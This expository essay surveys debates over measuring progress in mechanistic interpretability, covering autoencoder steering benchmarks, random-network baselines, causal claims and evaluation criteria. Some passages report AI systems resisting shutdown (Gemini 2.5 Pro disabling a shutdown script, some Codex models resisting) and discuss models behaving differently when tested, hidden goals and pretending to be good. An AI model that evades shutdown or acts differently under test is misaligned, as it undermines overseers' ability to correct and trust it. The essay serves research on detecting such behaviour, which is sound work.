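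The model had to work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$. In a separate test, each method had to detect whether a text contained the concept, with the same kind of score as in the harmful-prompt test.

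| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, item chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
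| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Prompting beat every other method at steering, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoder's stayed at about 0.17. An answer that avoids a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of the answers steered with an autoencoder scored zero on at least one of the three marks.

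Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels. Automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so a useful item may be mislabelled. Using labelled examples to choose items raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports this explanation. However, the same change slightly lowered the steering score, so an item that is good for recognising a concept may be bad for producing it.

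Autoencoders did better in a later study. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that writers had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for items active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, autoencoders did about as well as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting was still better.

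The comparison with LoRA is slightly uneven, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the new tags are simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags. But when Jørgensen and Hansen scored only how well the answers included the concept, autoencoders had almost caught up with prompting, which easier tags alone would not explain. So AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen item can do, though the new method gets its advantage from labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with an autoencoder as a kind of controlled damage, which makes a model less useful in a product. They think steering is mainly useful for research, since it shows whether an item has the effect its label suggests.

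### Finding what nobody was looking for

In both the harmful-prompt test and AxBench, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. This favours methods that learn from labelled examples, just as Bob had the advantage in Casper's parable because he knew what to count. Autoencoders should be most useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, and most of their successes have come in such cases.

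Google DeepMind describes a project in which researchers used autoencoders to study why language models make up facts. The researchers found features they hadn't been looking for, which seemed to be active when the model had information about a person or thing and inactive when it didn't. Changing the values of these features made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline simple questions it could have answered.

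Smith and colleagues also found the autoencoder useful while preparing the harmful-prompt test. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team fixed this flaw in the data before running the comparison, in which the linear probe beat the autoencoder.

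Even here, the advantage may be small. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni's group could find similar flaws with an ordinary probe, by reading the texts that the probe responded to most strongly. In another case, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. Autoencoders helped, but the teams also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could have made much of the same progress with a good search tool. These cases also don't show how often a search through thousands of items finds nothing. A tester would need to hide many different surprises in many models and count how many each method finds per day of work.

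The team decided to put less effort into autoencoders. It still considers them powerful for discovery, but thinks that once researchers know what they want to study, they are better off building a dataset for it.

### A distant goal and a task for today

Disappointment with autoencoders was one reason Google DeepMind's team changed its whole approach. The team wants advanced AI to turn out well for humanity, but it can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet. It now starts with a more specific long-term goal, called a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then chooses a proxy task that it can try on a current model. For this goal, the task was to suppress one model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is useful only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to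 the North Star.

They then start with the simplest methods. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer. It had learned from its instructions that it would shut down after asking for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when directly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

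Researchers who follow their curiosity can still use the procedure, but they should set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show whether the idea is right. The task can be a prediction, as long as it isn't only about interpretability. Someone who thinks an item represents awareness of being tested should predict a change in the model's behaviour, not just point to the item's label.

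The team admits that much of this isn't mechanistic interpretability. It defines "mechanistic" as using a model's internals and "interpretability" as explaining its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability used to require both, but the team now accepts work that involves either. Reading Gemini's written reasoning explains behaviour without using internals, while steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 used internals mainly to control behaviour, not to explain it. The team writes that "semantics are unimportant here" and thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether such work deserves the old name.

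This is very close to Krishnan's advice to discuss the ends and forget the word "interpretability". That is good advice for a team deciding what to do next, but the word matters to someone who wants to know whether interpretability research is succeeding. By the team's own definitions, its leading example of success is not interpretability, so it is little evidence that people understand networks better than before.

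### Actionability as a standard

Orgad and colleagues propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions outside the field that they would not otherwise have made. They cite Krishnan's article among the works behind the demand for results beyond understanding.

Actionability comes in degrees and has two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely researchers specify the action. *Validation* is how well they have tested whether it works. If a team studies the bank's network and writes that its findings "could make lending fairer", the work is low on both. If the team recommends deleting the postal-district column, the advice is concrete but untested. If it deletes the column, retrains the network and shows that wrongful refusals fall while defaults do not rise, the work is high on both. A robotics study that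 Orgad and colleagues mention comes close to this ideal. Its researchers worked out which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data.

The comparison must include ordinary methods, such as prompting. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". A new way of steering a model with autoencoders may beat every older steering method and still do worse than a sentence in the prompt, as AxBench showed. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

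It is often hard to tell whether people would have made the same decision without interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, argues that sceptics overlook many improvements that began with interpretability. For example, in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, later helped engineers design better models of a different type. These engineers might have found the same designs by trial and error, though perhaps more slowly. Comparing an interpretability tool with ordinary methods can test whether it works better today, but not whether interpretability deserves credit for an idea.

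### Proxies that mislead

Induction heads also show why the standard needs care, because the people who first studied them did not have those new designs in mind. David Bau made a similar argument in a December 2025 essay defending curiosity. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argued that nobody can predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader of Google DeepMind's statement made the same point by imagining Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its likely effects within ten years.

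Orgad and colleagues don't disagree with Bau, since they want researchers to keep track of what their work makes possible, not to give up work without an immediate use. Google DeepMind's team also accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks most researchers already prefer such work, so one more person would do more good in directed research. That argument depends on how many people do each kind of research, which the team admits it finds hard to judge. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 work also fits the team's view poorly, because by the team's own account it began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

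A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie a model tells without writing down its intention. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried a similar risk, because a vector chosen for producing the most misconduct might cause misconduct instead of revealing it.

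Measures from within the field have the same problem. Researchers often score an autoencoder by how well people or language models can explain its average item. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which 4,000 of the 131,000 items do all the copying of activations and make no sense to anyone, while each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. This autoencoder would score well because about 97% of its items would have a perfect explanation, but the explanations would cover none of the items that copy the activations.

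### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind published its statement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao still wants to understand networks completely, and thinks a full account of a network would work like a debugger, which shows a programmer a program's whole state. Programmers can also look for a fault by making the program print a few values at a time. This is quick to try, but each experiment reveals little and the overall picture may be wrong. Gao thinks a full account would be especially valuable when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, most obviously when a model may be good or only pretending to be good. Gao also expects understanding to carry over better to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

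Gao argues that this research does get feedback, because researchers can replace a network's activations with the values their explanations predict and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. A 2022 study used over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each) to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained its models from scratch to have few connections, so the results don't yet show that researchers can simplify an existing model this much.

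One reader replied that complete understanding is probably impossible, since a model absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person could hold it all in mind. The reader added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic approach. This is a good objection to the word "full", but it doesn't refute Gao's main argument. A partial debugger would still be useful for a model that behaves well whenever people test it. Task scores are least informative about such a model because the tasks are themselves tests.

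Critics of the pragmatic approach also complain that judging work by task scores discourages research aimed at understanding. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive. If it has to compete with prompting on the same benchmark, the projects that continue will be those that raise the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. On AxBench, for example, the winning method reveals nothing about what happens inside the network.

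Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because a proxy task can require understanding, as do the contest to find a model's hidden goal and predicting what a small change to a prompt will do. The team also judges new methods and insights by different standards. A method has to beat simpler ones, while an insight mainly has to lead to a surprising prediction that comes true. Task scores would do less damage if reviewers respected this distinction, but busy reviewers may well prefer benchmark results to insights because anyone can compare two numbers.

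### Six aims under one name

Researchers have not settled this disagreement by choosing a side. A post entitled *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps both get something important right and both miss something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, count six research orientations, each with its own aims and its own idea of success:

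| Orientation | Main aim | Measure of success | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without waiting for full understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how a network computes its outputs | Whether explanations match the computation and let people simulate it | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Whether signs of sudden change match the formation of mechanisms | Unknown |
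| Across time | Predict and control what a model will learn | Accuracy of forecasts and effects of changes to training | Unknown |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | Low |
| Automated | Use AI to analyse more than people could | Coverage, scale and faithfulness of the analysis | Low |

The ratings in the last column are the survey's own judgments, not measurements. Ambitious research gets a high rating for what it would achieve if it succeeded, since its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Introspective research gets a low rating because a model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that is unrelated to what it computed. Lipton saw the same fault in commentary from a separately trained model.

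Barez and colleagues regard the orientations as compatible, and many projects combine several. But success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. A forecast of what a model will learn can be accurate even if nobody can explain the finished model. A pragmatic team may solve its task with a prompt and learn nothing about the network's mechanisms. The across-time orientation also includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. This is close to what Bob did in Casper's parable, where it was meant as the alternative to interpretability.

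Teams with different orientations also judge sparse autoencoders differently. A pragmatic team that wants to steer a model has little reason to use them while prompting works better. An ambitious team has to care about reconstruction error, because whatever the reconstruction leaves out remains unexplained. A team working on automation may use an autoencoder to produce thousands of candidate items for language models to label and people to check, and can tolerate a fair number of bad ones. A fall in reconstruction error could therefore be progress for the ambitious team but make no difference to the pragmatic one.

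## Judging progress by the quality of explanations

Google DeepMind's team counts a new method as progress if it beats simpler methods at a useful task. People who regard networks as ordinary scientific objects, as Erasmus and colleagues do, would first ask whether researchers' claims about them are true. A steering vector may work even if its label is wrong, just as lemons cured scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C, and a correct account of a network may be useless for years. If networks are ordinary scientific objects, the field makes progress when its claims survive the tests that other sciences use, such as comparison with a control.

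### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 cubes have no connection with the photographs, and researchers accept any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 500 cubes will pass. One standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here lowers the threshold to five in a million.

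*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. A network with random weights can serve as the equivalent of the dead fish, because it has learned nothing. The paper's simplest demonstration randomises the weights of BERT, an early language model, and runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlate "significantly" with whether the review is positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicts this better than chance.

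Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of the correlations, but a probe can still beat guessing, even on a random network. The network starts from the same numbers each time it is given the word "terrible", and traces of those numbers survive in its later layers, where a probe can learn to recognise them. The information is there, but it came from the input and the network didn't compute it.

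### Explanations of random networks

Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia, a family of open language models often used in research, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge which marked words in a set of texts were marked correctly. In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, but in the smallest models they scored lower for the random networks.

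As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent starting point. Scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect the absence of structure, but it can't show whether the structure comes from training or from the text.

The explanations for the random networks may even be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and an autoencoder might describe that faithfully. But the items are less interesting, because at every depth they tend to respond to only one word or a few. In trained networks, items in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as you would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. A high average score doesn't reveal this difference.

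Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder, for example by fixing its directions at random values and training only the rest. If the usual measures show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, it should easily beat such baselines. The differences were small:

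| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the baselines was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they stayed within about 37 degrees of where they started. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any given concept, with a similarity near 0 on a scale where 1 means identical. Turning it by 37 degrees can raise the similarity to about 0.6, so this autoencoder could still learn quite a lot. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than the success of one with fixed directions would be.

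A second experiment avoided this complication because Korznikov and colleagues knew the right answer. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 directions, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four designs of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations fairly well without finding the directions they are made of. Real networks may arrange their concepts differently, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how much an autoencoder misses in a real network.

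### Testing against a hundred random networks

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the real one. If $k$ out of $B$ random copies match or beat the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies and no matches, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 copies match, $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the result could easily be a false positive. Twenty copies are enough to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none match.

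The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies of the network for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available in the words' initial embeddings.

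The last experiment tested a better-known claim, that language models learn where places are. A probe on the input embeddings of place names in a small Pythia model could account for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the layers were randomised, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The probe did better with the trained layers, and in the final ones the advantage was much too large to be due to chance. This supports a weaker version of the claim, since much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

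The choice of random copy determines what the comparison tests. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising only the layers above the starting numbers, as in the experiment with places, tests whether those layers add anything. Researchers can also randomise a single block, or compare a finished network with an earlier stage of its own training.

### When several explanations fit

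Beating a random network is a weak test, because a trained network may still have several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that the bank's network contains two components, A and B. Both switch on when an applicant has a late payment, and the network refuses the applicant if either is on. One researcher switches off B and finds that every decision stays the same, so A seems to be the mechanism. Another switches off A, finds the same, and concludes that the mechanism is B.

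The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, but a different experiment shows that both are wrong. If someone forces A on for an applicant with a clean record, the network refuses the applicant. The explanation that mentions only B predicts an approval, so it is wrong. Forcing B on refutes the explanation that mentions only A. Only the explanation that includes both components predicts every result. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations.

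The problem also occurs in actual networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined all the candidate explanations of some very small networks. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's computation perfectly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers can get a substantially different circuit in larger networks just by using other examples of the same concept.

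To show that a network follows an algorithm, researchers often look for a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, then check that swapping activations between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved the more general result that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They found nearly perfect maps even for randomly initialised Pythia models, on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. The map itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear maps, but they then have to assume that the network stores its information in a simple way.

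When the evidence doesn't distinguish between explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, with a measure of uncertainty. People who believe that each network follows one true algorithm have just as much reason to do this, because they still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

The paper takes a pragmatic view and says, "There is no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network." Researchers have to choose which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and the right choices depend on their purpose. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Beisbart and Räz said much the same about audiences and their questions. The standards are therefore compatible with judging research by its usefulness. A team that reports success on a useful task without a random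 baseline can also be reporting a false positive, like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon.

### What a claim has to state

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want researchers to state three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity they want to measure. The *intervention class* is the set of changes they may make to the network to measure it. The *equivalence class* contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

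They also rank claims on a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a chatbot refuses some harmful requests. The lowest claim is that certain activations predict refusals. The next is that changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses. The highest is about one occasion, for example that the chatbot would have refused this particular request if its activations had been different. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

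A probe gives evidence only for the lowest rung. Suppose one layer of the bank's network has just two activations. The first, $a_1$, is the applicant's number of late payments, and the second, $a_2$, is their age in decades. The rest of the network computes the risk of default as a percentage:

$$\text{risk} = 15 + 4a_1 + 0 \times a_2$$

The network gives an applicant with two late payments a risk of 23%, whatever their age. A probe can read the age off $a_2$ perfectly, but the network doesn't use it, and changing $a_2$ from 3 to 6 leaves the risk at 23%. A researcher relying on the probe might still report that the network "encodes age" or even that it takes age into account.

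The probe estimated how accurately someone can read age from the activations, but the regulator asked how much the risk changes when only the information about age changes. Answering that requires an intervention, such as replacing $a_2$ with the value from an older applicant.

An intervention can also mislead. If younger applicants in the data tend to have more late payments, a probe for age may learn to use both activations. Changing the activations along the probe's direction will then also change $a_1$, and therefore the risk, even if the network doesn't use age. "The network uses age" and "the network uses something correlated with age" remain in the same equivalence class until the researcher finds applicants whose age and payment record vary independently.

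Networks carry information they don't need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a 2026 paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, cites language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they learned. The same is true of the human brain. Scientists can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how a person will categorise it.

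Joshi and colleagues also examined how often the wording of a claim goes beyond the evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main classification under human supervision, and put 53.5% of the claims on a higher rung than the method behind them. This figure is quite uncertain. It falls to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and seven language models that repeated the classification from fixed instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%. Hedges such as "may encode" didn't count in a claim's favour. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study is about language and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

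The word "encodes" shows how hard the classification is. The study put it on the top rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, the lowest rung. If people who have thought carefully about the word can place it on both rungs, readers probably do too.

People who judge progress by the quality of explanations have a further argument against relying on proxy tasks alone. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. A probe that detects question marks would have done well on the first version of Smith and colleagues' test for harmful prompts, but would be useless as a safeguard. A pragmatic team could answer that it can find such failures by testing on more varied prompts, without any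 theory of causes. That often works, but somebody still has to think of the alternative explanation to choose the right prompts.

### From one network to the next

Evidence can support a claim about one network without supporting it for any other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two networks to contain the "same" mechanism. Two components might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions in their networks, connect to other components in the same way or have similar weights. Researchers who claim that a finding generalises should specify in which of these respects it does.

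Trott tested two of them on a simple component, an attention head that draws information from the previous word or word fragment, using four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting points. The heads appeared at almost the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps (roughly two billion word fragments), though slightly earlier in larger models. Their positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

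So the claim that these heads form after about two billion word fragments might carry over to another model in the family, but the claim that head 1 in layer 3 attends to the previous word probably won't. The experiment covers an easy case, since the models had similar designs and the same training data. It also measured only what the heads attend to, not whether the models depend on those heads.

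One objection is that interpretability findings needn't generalise at all. An auditor who has to approve a bank's network only needs to understand that network, and automated tools may soon make it easy to examine each new one from scratch. Trott replies that most researchers in the field seem to want general findings, and that even a complete catalogue of individual networks would need a theory to make sense of it. This is a good reply for scientists, but it doesn't give the auditor a reason to care about general findings, so whether a finding has to generalise depends on what it will be used for.

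### A logic of inference

Hu and colleagues think the field has plenty of tools for looking inside networks but no agreed way to get from the results to a claim about a mechanism. They propose a series of questions, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience. Researchers should ask whether they are studying the right kind of thing (a neuron, say, or a pattern across many neurons), whether the network uses the information they found, what job the component does, how the jobs fit together, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. At every stage they should also ask how far the answer depends on how they measured it. If they find that individual components vary across networks or conditions while some larger pattern is stable, they may have to return to the first question.

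It is easy to miss that a component can affect a behavior without its function being to produce that behavior. If scientists temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region does. The opposite error can occur in neural networks, where a component looks less important than it was if others take over its function.

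Comparing several interventions can show how the parts fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When scientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. The two halves therefore back each other up, rather like the bank's components A and B. No experiment on one half alone could have established this.

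The argument rests on such examples. Hu and colleagues don't test whether researchers who follow their questions make fewer mistakes, and the questions don't specify how much evidence is enough. Their most useful point may be that even if researchers succeed in finding a mechanism in a network trained on scientific data, it is only a hypothesis about the world, which biologists or physicists would have to test independently.

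### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues turn many of these demands into measurements. They complain that researchers report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines and reward explanations that are persuasive over ones that are faithful. They propose judging every method on five dimensions (the tests in the last column are made up):

| Dimension | Question | Possible test on the loan network |
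|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the components' real effects? | Remove each component and compare the change in risk with its score |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Count the refusals on which they have a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with a new random seed |
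| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, then keep only them, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Ask loan officers to predict new decisions with and without it |

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove a component, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they keep only that component. In the example with two components, suppose the behaviour is refusing applicants with late payments. Removing A changes nothing, so its necessity is 0. Keeping only A also changes nothing, so its sufficiency is 1. Researchers who reported only one of these scores would conclude either that A is the mechanism or that it is irrelevant, depending on which score they used.

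Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies, and that a method's results can depend on the task.

### Whether the standards need an audience

Researchers can measure the first four dimensions without specifying an audience. These dimensions are stricter than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions in one respect. A complete list of the network's weights would fail on specificity, because removing all the weights destroys every behaviour. But a list of 50,000 weights that were necessary and sufficient for the effect of late payments, and had little effect on anything else, could pass on all four dimensions even if nobody could understand it.

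Finding the list would be progress in describing the network, and perhaps in controlling it. But if interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model, it wouldn't yet be progress in interpretability. Only the last dimension tests for understanding, and it requires an audience. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the field where the model is used, or the reverse. The last dimension is also risky to rely on alone, because many of the explanations in the results on random networks were easy to understand.

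Naming an audience may seem unnecessary in mechanistic interpretability because the audience has usually been the same. Williams and colleagues say the field's main aim is to provide insights for researchers and developers, which they distinguish from producing explanations for the general public. A researcher who writes that a result "makes the network more interpretable" probably means more interpretable to other researchers.

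Purpose is harder to avoid, even on the first four dimensions, because someone has to choose the behaviour, the measure of performance and the smallest effect worth counting. Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts, because the level that matters most depends on the question. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. This is close to the pragmatic standard, except that an explanation must be useful because it is right about causes.

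### A claim that someone could check

Suppose a team announces: "Our new method is a major step towards understanding how the bank's network assesses risk." Nobody could show that this is false. The team could replace it with something like the following, in which all the figures are invented:

> In the current version of the network, a late payment raises the estimated risk by 4 percentage points on average. When we replace the activations of a group of 40 neurons with their average values, this effect falls to 0.5 points on 2,000 applications that we did not use to find the group. None of 100 random groups of the same size reduced the effect as much. Other groups may work equally well. After reading our description of the group, 60 loan officers correctly predicted 82% of the network's decisions on new applications, compared with 74% for 60 officers who read a description produced by the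 previous method. We have not tested other versions of the network or other audiences.

The estimand is the change in the effect of a late payment, and the intervention is replacing activations with averages. The comparison with 100 random groups gives a p-value of about 0.01. A stricter team would also run its whole method on randomised networks to see whether it finds an equally impressive group there. In the sentence about other groups, the team acknowledges that the mechanism it found may not be the only one.

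The comparison between the two sets of officers makes this a claim about progress, because it identifies what the new method improves on. This part of the claim could be false even if the rest were true. If another bank repeated the study and found the same effect of the 40 neurons but no difference between the two sets of officers, the team would still have discovered something about the network, but it would not have made the network easier for loan officers to predict.
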